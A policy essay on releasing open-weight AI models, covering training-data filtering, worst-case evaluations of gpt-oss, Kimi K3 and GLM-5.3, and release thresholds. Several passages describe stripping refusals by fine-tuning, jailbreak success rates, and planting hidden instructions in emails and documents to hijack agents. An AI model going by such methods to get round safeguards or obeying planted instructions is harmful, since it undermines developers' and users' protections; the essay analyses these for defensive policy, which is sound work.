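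Other researchers try to train models that confine dangerous knowledge to a separate group of weights, which the developer can delete before publication. The developer could then keep the complete model for vetted users and publish the reduced one. So far the method has worked only on small models.

### Biology and hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. Much of the biology that worries evaluators is precise knowledge. If a particular experiment is missing from the training data, a model can't easily infer its result from the rest.

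Hacking depends much more on general skill. A model finds security flaws the same way it finds ordinary bugs, by working out what a program will do with unexpected input. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) matches offensive abilities with defensive ones, often in almost identical terms. Malware and security tools, for example, both require a model to design, write and automate security software. A developer can leave collections of known attacks out of the training data, but a model that can't program would be of little use to most customers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that developers have economic reasons to improve models' coding regardless of what happens in security.

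The few available results fit this explanation. Moonshot's restrictions on K3.1 Pro, which included removing cybersecurity data, lowered its hacking score by only about a tenth. Beam's developer left malware, exploits and practical guidance for attackers out of Beam's training data, and trained the model to refuse. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's ability on 50 hacking challenges was still "competent but clearly bounded". The developer doesn't appear to have tested an unfiltered version, so the filter's effect is unclear. Casper and colleagues consider filtering for hacking an open question.

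Filtering out biology data isn't certain to work either. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss had no useful effect, and they suspect the details of the filter matter a great deal. Developers rarely publish enough of those details for anyone to compare filters that worked with ones that didn't.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

*Open Technical Problems* has 22 authors, four of whom work at AISI. Its list covers the whole life of a model, from training data to the copies in circulation.

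| Stage | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which dangers filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Training methods | How to make unlearning last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it finds |
| Tests under modification | How to build common benchmarks; which modifications a worst-case test should include; how to identify the attacks and defences that matter; how to test thousands of models |
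| Staged release | Whether users could reconstruct parts of a model that the developer keeps back; how to make such split models cheap and fast; whether secure hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models | How to make watermarks survive changes; how to work out which model another came from; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

Researchers made some progress on durable safeguards during 2026. *TamperBench* provides a common test of tamper resistance, and Glarou and Jaggi followed up a suggestion by Casper and colleagues that defences might last longer if developers applied them during the original training. Teaching models false information looks less promising. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false biology into the training text and found no convincing benefit over filtering. The false documents sometimes raised the models' scores, perhaps because they taught the models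 enough vocabulary to guess better.

Casper and colleagues also checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, often in a few sentences. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of modified versions, and no developer mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may use safeguards they don't document, but regulators and customers can't give them credit for those.

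### What a regulator could demand

Nobody knows how to build a safeguard that cannot be removed, so a regulator could not reasonably require one. It could require developers to stop counting refusals and external classifiers as protection against deliberate misuse of downloaded weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which the leading open-weight developer Z.ai wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, acknowledges that users can trivially bypass external safeguards and that a little further training can often remove refusals. It describes filtering as one of the most durable defences. However, Casper and colleagues found no mention of filtering for safety in the 2025 report on Z.ai's own GLM-4.5, so a regulator would need to check what developers do as well as what they recommend.

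For biology, a regulator could require developers of highly capable models to filter their training data, or to explain why they didn't. Filtering takes little computing power, although it also requires skilled staff and means discarding some data. The requirement would have to apply before training starts, because a developer that omits the filter can add it only by retraining the model. Developers should also have to disclose, at least to the regulator, what they removed, how much, and how they checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mentioned filtering in 2025 gave precise answers to these questions.

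A regulator could also ask for an independent estimate of how much money, data and expertise it would take to restore the missing ability. The testers should try several kinds of modification, check whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens the protection, and give the model access to the information it lacks. Requiring the protection to withstand a fixed number of training steps would be a poor substitute, because the same filter can look strong or weak depending on the test, and an attacker who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands.

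The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the real-world effectiveness of these safeguards a key evidence gap, and Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should open models only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce the risks. Current evidence could justify giving a well-tested biology filter some credit, mainly as protection against people with little expertise, but it doesn't yet justify relying on built-in safeguards to release a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

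## Testing a model before its weights are published

No safeguard built into a published model is certain to last, so testing before release has to include a worst-case evaluation, which measures what other people could make the model do. A test of a closed model can count refusals and classifiers as protection, because the developer keeps them running. The evaluator of an open-weight model should assume that someone will remove the refusals, train the model further in a dangerous subject and give it good tools.

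Testing only the released version of an open-weight model can measure its willingness to answer rather than its knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI's researchers had trained further scored above 20%, their rough estimate for human experts.

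It is reasonable to assume that the refusals are gone. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Tools and background information can matter as much as further training. In *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*, the security firm noze (2026) cites an example from the creators of CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws. One model, running in the same software each time, solved 3.45% of the tasks with the least information about the flaw and 17.12% with the most. An attacker who has studied a target can supply that kind of information, so a test that withholds it will underestimate the danger.

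### Which attackers to model

A state laboratory could do very different things with a model's weights than a student with a laptop could. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that evaluators should describe the attacker they have in mind before they start testing. The proposed profile covers the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

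Few developers describe attackers this specifically. Zhang examined the published safety policies of twelve companies in April 2026. Magic, a coding company, gave the clearest description, imagining a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Most of the detailed descriptions came from developers of closed models. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published any, although they have the least control over their models after release.

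A test result can depend heavily on the attacker the evaluator assumes. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack each time it tries. An attacker who makes five independent attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success, and one who makes a hundred has about an 87% chance. An evaluator who reports only one of these figures has made an assumption, stated or not, about the attacker's time and money. Retrying is also easier in some settings than others. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws can fail repeatedly in private, while someone inside a company's network risks detection with each attempt.

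The person who misuses an open-weight model may not be the person who modified it, since a novice can download a version that an expert has trained. A profile of a single attacker with one level of skill leaves out this case. An evaluator worried about novices should therefore have skilled people modify the model, then assess what a novice could do with the result.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk from modification among well-resourced attackers. This is a good reason to assume a well-resourced attacker when testing a model like Kimi K3, but a weaker reason to ignore poorer attackers, who may be able to rent a modified copy from someone else.

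### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, carried out the most thorough published test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker with strong machine learning skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They assumed this attacker could not have built a comparable model from scratch. They specified most of Zhang's attributes, but not the size of the attacker's team or how much time the attacker has.

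OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. To find out, OpenAI's researchers first trained a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained the model for maximum ability in biology, using a web browser, and in hacking, using a computer terminal. They never released these versions.

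Under OpenAI's own risk policy, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High in both areas. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. They also tested the open-weight models R1-0528 from DeepSeek, Kimi K2 from Moonshot and Qwen3 Thinking from Alibaba.

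| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Significantly better |
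| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

The troubleshooting test is the most convincing of these because it is hard to pass by having read the answer online. Experts with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used that weren't on the internet, then introduced mistakes. Twelve other experts answered one question on each of 52 procedures to provide a human baseline. Across the biology tests, the modified model did well on written questions that require biological expertise, including practical know-how, but it was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

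Further training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 security puzzles and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, neither model completed a single attack without hints. Other methods of improving gpt-oss's performance added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set.

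OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model had not reached the High level in either area. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models without advancing the frontier much. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The conclusion is credible for 2025, but OpenAI tested its own product, and the researchers list several ways they could have underestimated the model. Their training sets were small and left out important skills, including finding new flaws in real software, and their tools were basic. They also didn't try long further training on the biology texts that OpenAI had reduced or removed from the original data. On the other hand, they may have overestimated the extra risk from gpt-oss, because they didn't train the rival open-weight models for harm,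 and those models may be more dangerous than they looked.

Better training wouldn't fix the comparison with o3, because OpenAI could detect misuse of o3 and close accounts. An open-weight model with the same abilities would still add risk, so the comparison with other open-weight models is the better measure of marginal risk.

Wallace and colleagues point out a flaw in that measure. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last, models can become dangerous through a series of small advances, none of which looks significant. For example, ten releases that each add three points to the best open-weight score raise it by thirty points. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also judge a model's abilities in absolute terms.

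### Kimi K3, four days before release

Government testers usually get an open-weight model when everyone else does. Kimi K3 was an exception because Moonshot offered it as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI had planned to examine the model after the weights were published, but it also ran a quick joint test with CAISI beforehand. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

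K3's 32% on ExploitBench, the Chrome exploit test, was far below the scores of the leading American models. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, published the following month, gives 76.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. These percentages include partial progress, because ExploitBench awards credit for 16 separate achievements on each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. K3 didn't run a program of its choice in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 of them on average. An attacker who gets most of the way to an exploit still can't take control of the target, so for K3 as it stood, the lack of any complete exploit outweighed the concern raised by its 32% score.

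K3 did better on the simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. According to TechInformed, the early steps involve exploring the network and breaking into web applications, while the later ones take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so step 17 isn't really halfway.

The average also doesn't show the most important result, which is that K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it and gave it a way into the network. Four closed models had already completed the same attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for K3's true success rate runs from less than 1% to about 45%. If the true rate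 is 10%, an attacker who can try 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

Irregular, a private company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found K3 much more reliable in long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's sets. On a harder set, K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

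The joint test gave a useful early warning, but it wasn't a worst-case evaluation. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the testers ran only some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone. They reported no biology tests and no results for a version with further training. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably didn't lower its scores much. Training it specifically for hacking might have raised its scores. Forkast reported that Moonshot released the weights on July 27, as planned.

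### What safeguard tests can add

Safeguard tests measure how often a model refuses and how easily someone can get past its refusals with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak. CAISI ran a set of these tests on GLM-5.2 after its release. The results show what the least skilled users can get from the model without modifying it, but they show little about what a skilled attacker could get, because a skilled attacker would remove the refusals.

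CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The best of 30 publicly known jailbreaks didn't help much, and jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. But the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve writing working exploits without stating any criminal aim. Its refusals seem to have depended more on the wording of a request than on the work involved, so a user could avoid most of them by leaving out the motive.

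In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer could waste an attacker's time, so this test measures how often and how fully the model answers, but can't show how much it would help.

The comparison was partly realistic, because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' classifiers running and the open-weight models without any, as users would normally encounter them. For its capability tests, it turned the American models' classifiers off. However, it left the refusals trained into every model in place and tested no version of GLM-5.2 with them removed. CAISI describes the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

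CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 could be hijacked when used as an agent. An agent is a model that uses tools such as email on its own, and an attacker can try to hijack it by hiding instructions in something it reads. CAISI planted attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

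Good test results on hijacking are more likely to hold after release than good results on refusals, because the owner of an agent wants it to resist hijacking and has no reason to train that resistance away. A company could still weaken it by accident when fine-tuning the model for its own purposes, so a developer that advertises this resistance should retest it after some ordinary fine-tuning.

### How quickly a result can expire

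Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, less than two months after releasing GLM-5.2 and five weeks after CAISI published its assessment. According to Z.ai, both models share the same base model, which is the product of the long first stage of training, and all the improvement came from later training.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (869 exploit-writing tasks), two hours each | 29 solved | 105 solved |
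| ExploitGym, six hours each | 39 solved | 130 solved |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% |

By August, it was clear that GLM-5.2 could become much better at hacking than CAISI had found in its July assessment. The weights already had that potential when they were released, so the assessment did not show the limit of what they could do.

These are Z.ai's own figures, and its model card describes the ExploitBench set-up only for GLM-5.3, so the comparison with GLM-5.2 may not be exact. GLM-5.2's score looks sound, because UK AISI and CAISI also give it 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment, though CAISI's July report had put it at 21%. GLM-5.3's score has some support too, because Anthropic found the model almost as good at writing complete exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, which had scored 57% in CAISI's tests. But Z.ai has a commercial interest in a high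 score, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. The best evidence that the improvement was real is therefore probably the working attacks on Firefox that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 in October.

An outsider might not have been able to do the same, because Z.ai has a skilled team and knew its own model far better than a stranger would. Z.ai also doesn't say how much the extra training cost. The company writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it increased this training, but Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Whether or not Z.ai intended the gain, a developer can't assume that a model's hacking ability will stay close to its score on the day of release.

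The jump also makes OpenAI's cyber result less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues found that further training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, and traced most of its failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. GLM-5.3 improved at long software tasks as well as at hacking, so Z.ai may have fixed weaknesses like these. OpenAI's finding may still hold for gpt-oss, a much smaller model, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about other models or about what the training methods of 2026 could do.

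The joint test of Kimi K3 calls for the same caution, because it covered only the version that Moonshot was offering. It couldn't show what K3 could do after someone else had trained it for a few months. It also couldn't show what GLM-5.3 would do, since GLM-5.3 is a different model with a much higher ExploitBench score. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, nonetheless cites the test when it suggests that the alarm over GLM-5.3 may exceed the threat.

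Evaluators can allow for this by training the model as hard as current methods permit, as OpenAI did, and then adding a margin for better methods. The framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI supports such a margin, since it recommends more cautious warning levels for open-weight models than for closed ones. Evaluators can also repeat the tests when training methods improve. The weights can't be recalled by then, but defenders can learn that a model they had stopped worrying about now needs attention.

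### Who should test, and for how long

A developer is best placed to run a worst-case evaluation because it has the weights before anyone else, knows how it trained the model, and owns the equipment to train it further. However, it also wants to release the model, which gives it an incentive to find reassuring results. Outside testers have less of this incentive, but so far they have had either poor access or bad timing.

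| Model | Weights published | Government results published | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 days after |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 8, 2026 | 22 days after |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 4 days before |

The delay did little harm in the first case. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, and it had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1. But nobody could have known on November 6 that the delay would do so little harm. With GLM-5.2, CAISI could run the weights on its own servers and test far more thoroughly than it later tested K3, but the results came too late to affect the release.

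Outside testers need the weights, or an equivalent service that lets them fine-tune the model, before publication. Closed developers have a strong reason to withhold this access, since a leaked copy could destroy their business. A company that intends to publish the weights within weeks has much less reason to do so, but its testers would still need good security, because a leak would matter a great deal if the test showed that the model was too dangerous to publish. They would also need a version that doesn't refuse requests, some account of what the developer removed from the training data, and permission to publish their findings.

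During the two-week delay before it published GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. This gave people outside the company a chance to find problems while Z.ai could still respond. It's unclear how independent the partners were, or whether any of them could train the model further.

A few days are enough to run automated tests and find out whether a model is clearly more capable than any that people can already download. The K3 assessment appeared a week after launch and answered that question reasonably well for hacking. A worst-case evaluation takes longer because it involves collecting data, training several versions of the model and working out why the weaker ones failed. Trials with human volunteers take longer still, because the organisers have to recruit and supervise the participants, but they come closer to measuring how much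 a model helps a person, which is the question that matters. Zhang describes a trial in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search.

Two weeks, as with GLM-5.3, is probably too short for all of this if the work starts only when the model is finished. A developer can instead run the slow tests for a month or two while training continues, then use the last two weeks to check that the final version hasn't changed much. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss whose abilities were similar to the final one's. If Z.ai had given outsiders an early version of GLM-5.3 in July, they would have had twice as long to test it, and the weights could still have been released on the same day.

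Only a few models need this much work. Özcan and colleagues point out that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models are about 400 times larger than others, and argue against treating them as one category. A small model that is clearly weaker than what people can already download needs little more than a check that it is weaker. For a model near the frontier, even a month of good testing leaves doubt. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, after extensive testing of its closed model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still couldn't confidently rule out that the model might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could release it anyway and monitor how people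 used it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor use in this way.

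## Deciding when weights may be published

A worst-case evaluation estimates how dangerous a model could become, but a developer or regulator still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. They can compare the model with what attackers can already get, or with a fixed limit on danger. The first approach can let risk rise gradually, while the second can block the release of models that would add almost no risk.

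### Marginal risk

The comparison with what already exists gives the marginal risk of a release:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Some risk exists even without the release, because attackers can already use other downloadable models, closed models whose safeguards sometimes fail, search engines, textbooks and hired experts. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues made the comparison with this existing risk central to the debate. They objected that studies often showed an open model helping with some harm without checking whether existing tools would have helped as much. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the same reasoning in a report on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out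 for later models, and it advised the government to keep monitoring the risks.

Concordia AI and Z.ai write in their November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

Even a well-measured comparison can miss the build-up of small advances that Wallace and colleagues warned about. If a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, six developers could in turn publish models that each add exactly 10%, and together these would raise the risk by about 77%.

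| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| 2 | 110 | 121 | 21% |
| 3 | 121 | 133 | 33% |
| 4 | 133 | 146 | 46% |
| 5 | 146 | 161 | 61% |
| 6 | 161 | 177 | 77% |

All six pass the test, yet the risk has risen by 77%, and two more such releases would bring it to more than double its original level. The rule fails because each approved release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Concordia AI and Z.ai recognise the problem and suggest that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend requires a different threshold, but they don't say how large a total increase would be too much.

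A regulator could instead measure every release against the risk on a fixed date. If it allowed a total rise of 30%, the first two releases would pass and the third would fail. That would stop the gradual rise in risk, but it would also refuse the third developer a step no bigger than the first two took. Developers would also have a reason to rush their models out before the allowance ran out.

The 77% figure also depends on defences not improving. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each release, it rises by only 30% over six releases. If they cut it by 10% each time, the risk falls by about 6% overall. Nobody can measure real risks this precisely, but the arithmetic shows why a baseline has to include what defenders have repaired as well as what attackers can download.

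### Absolute thresholds

An absolute threshold stays where it is however many models other developers release. OpenAI's High level for biology works roughly like this.

A fixed capability threshold works less well once someone publishes a model above it. For example, a rule might forbid publishing any model that solves at least half of a certain set of hacking tasks. If one developer ignores the rule and publishes a model that solves 60%, everyone who follows it must still withhold models that solve 55%. Withholding them does little to hinder attackers, who can use the stronger model, and leaves legitimate users with fewer choices.

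Özcan and colleagues give a rough example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't match Anthropic's own risk measures, so R1 may have been much less useful for weapons. The example therefore supports the claim that companies apply different standards more strongly than the claim that the dangerous ability was already available.

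A regulator can combine the two approaches. Below the threshold, developers would publish after ordinary checks. Above it, they could publish only if people could already download an equally dangerous model that was as cheap and easy to run. This would prevent a series of releases above the threshold, each slightly more dangerous than the last, without withholding abilities that everyone already has. But once one developer broke the rule, others could publish equally dangerous models without breaking it, so regulators would have to enforce it most strictly against whoever was about to publish the first model above the threshold.

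Thresholds also need a margin for error. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that AI companies often leave one out, even though tests can underestimate a model, safeguards can fail and abilities can improve after testing. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where a public authority, not each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The jump in hacking ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows why the margin should be especially wide for open weights.

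Ziosi and colleagues also find no agreed way to add up different kinds of risk, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A developer can sometimes block a dangerous use of a closed model and still sell access for other uses, but can't reliably block that use once the weights are public. One unacceptable risk is therefore normally enough reason to withhold the weights, unless the developer can remove the dangerous ability from the model.

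### The zones proposed by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In their framework, Concordia AI and Z.ai apply thresholds only to models near the frontier. They ask developers to consider four things together:

- where and how people might use the model
- who might misuse it, from ordinary users to teams with resources comparable to the developer's
- which dangerous abilities a well-resourced group could bring out by modifying it
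- how well society could withstand the resulting harm

A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors outpace the fourth. An unacceptable model might therefore become acceptable once companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders. This makes sense, but it doesn't specify which countries' defences count, and published weights reach every country at once, including the least prepared.

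The result of this judgment puts the model in one of three zones.

**Green** means the developer may publish the weights in full. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable for the original model and for versions others might make, including those with refusals removed or harmful training added. The developer must still document the model and watch for reports of problems.

**Yellow** means the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions from the developer and the platforms that host the model. The developer can offer the model as a service while considering whether to publish the weights, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, release the model gradually, or approve particular uses.

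**Red.** The developer suspends or postpones the release if the model crosses a red line, such as those Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab have set for hacking and biological threats. If new evidence puts a published model in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw the weights, and other organisations have to limit the damage.

The green zone's requirement to consider modified versions is the best part of the scheme, because it prevents a developer from relying on refusals that modification can remove. The yellow zone is harder to apply because several of its precautions work only while the developer controls access, which ends with full publication. A yellow model should therefore stay restricted until new evidence, and not just time spent in a staged release, moves it into the green zone.

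Concordia AI and Z.ai set no numerical limits and prefer an overall judgment to a separate test for each consideration. They accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer keen to publish could therefore easily rate its model green, unless an outsider reviewed the decision.

They also recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data, later training, design, tools or release method. Under this recommendation, GLM-5.3 would have needed new tests even though it shared a base model with GLM-5.2.

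### Tiers of access

Özcan and colleagues propose a similar scheme with more attention to who gets access. Most models would remain open to everyone. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would be available only through restricted channels. If no channel were safe enough, the developer wouldn't release it at all.

One restricted channel would let approved researchers download the weights. Özcan and colleagues compare this with UK Biobank and dbGaP, which give approved scientists access to sensitive genetic and health data under security rules. Another would be a sandbox, a controlled environment where people can work with the model without receiving its weights.

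A sandbox is safer because nobody takes a copy away, but it limits the experiments researchers can run. Approved downloads allow more research but require trusting every recipient. If a thousand approved users each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%. One leak would make the model public permanently. This favours approving a few dozen well-protected institutions over thousands of individuals.

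These arrangements also cost money, because somebody has to check applicants, maintain servers and watch for misuse. Özcan and colleagues expect developers committed to openness to invest in that work. They want government testing institutes to lead on setting thresholds and test methods. Developers would then have to support each release with evidence, perhaps in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can create false confidence when the dangers are new or poorly understood. The difficulty is greater for open weights, because the developer would have to make the argument for every use and every modified version.

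### What developers' own frameworks require

In an April 2026 comparison of companies' 2025 frameworks, Ziosi and colleagues found that Meta and OpenAI used thresholds differently. If a model crossed certain thresholds, Meta would not release it or would stop developing it, but the company described the available precautions only in general terms. OpenAI tied particular safety and security measures to each new level a model reached.

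Thresholds that trigger extra safeguards suit a closed model, because OpenAI can add them as the model improves. Most of these safeguards stop working once the weights are public, so crossing the threshold has to block the release of an open-weight model. OpenAI came close to this approach with gpt-oss when it tested whether a maliciously trained version would reach its High capability level. The model stayed below that level, so the test did not show whether OpenAI would have withheld it otherwise.

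Meta's tripwires suit open weights better, but the framework that Özcan and colleagues examined in 2025 didn't commit the company to publishing its assessments. Meta published none for Llama 4, so outsiders couldn't check whether the model had come near a tripwire. According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, Meta acknowledges in a later version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, that methods for monitoring models after release remain underdeveloped, which is another reason to publish the evidence beforehand. Özcan and colleagues found only a system for moderating inputs at Mistral, and no further tests of dangerous abilities.

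Chinese developers also vary widely. Zhang found that DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not even described the attackers they have in mind. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute that develops its own models, has gone further and worked with Concordia AI on a general framework for frontier models. Many of that framework's precautions for the yellow zone rely on identity checks and restrictions on a service the developer controls. Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote the open-weight framework partly because those precautions stop working once the weights are published. The open-weight framework recommends practices but doesn't bind Z.ai to withhold any particular model.

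### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, three months before the framework appeared, but held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability. The German AI news site KIberblick reported in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* that the weights had been on Hugging Face since August 28.

Accounts differ about who could use the model before its weights were published. Concordia AI and Z.ai say that vetted partners got access first, followed by wider access through Z.ai's service, and that the weights came last. But My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that GLM-5.3 was initially available through Z.ai's coding products and API. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights came out, lists subscriptions from $18 a month. Paying customers may have had a more restricted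 version than the security partners, but they apparently didn't have to wait long for it.

The delay was also close to the normal gap at Moonshot, another Chinese company. Moonshot had waited 11 days after launching Kimi K3 to publish its weights, and it later waited 12 days for K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's decision was still notable because the company publicly connected the delay to safety, but its customers and competitors would barely have noticed the extra two or three days.

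Z.ai undercut the delay by publishing the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still withholding GLM-5.3. Flash has 320 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3, and its MIT licence imposes few conditions. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. Working from known flaws is easier than discovering new ones, and Anthropic, which ran the test, competes with Z.ai. Even so, a safety delay should cover every model that has much of the ability that prompted the delay.

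#### What two weeks could change

Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough to run automated tests and discover an obvious reason to stop, but much too short to repair the software that GLM-5.3 could attack. Z.ai said its models and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and My Big Plunge reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 53 of them at launch. The other 2,383 stayed undisclosed while Z.ai notified the projects. Maintainers may have fixed some of these privately, but they usually get 90 days, more than six times as long as Z.ai's delay.

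The severity of these flaws is also unclear. My Big Plunge describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios reported them as high or critical. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which could help well after the two weeks end if the maintainers have time to act on the results.

Z.ai could have used the delay to strengthen refusals, but it admitted that it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the model after publication. The refusals also seem to have been weak before anyone changed the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which benefits from the comparison, and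 they tested Claude with protections that Z.ai could not have attached permanently to a downloadable file. Their result is still good evidence that two weeks of work hadn't made GLM-5.3 refuse reliably.

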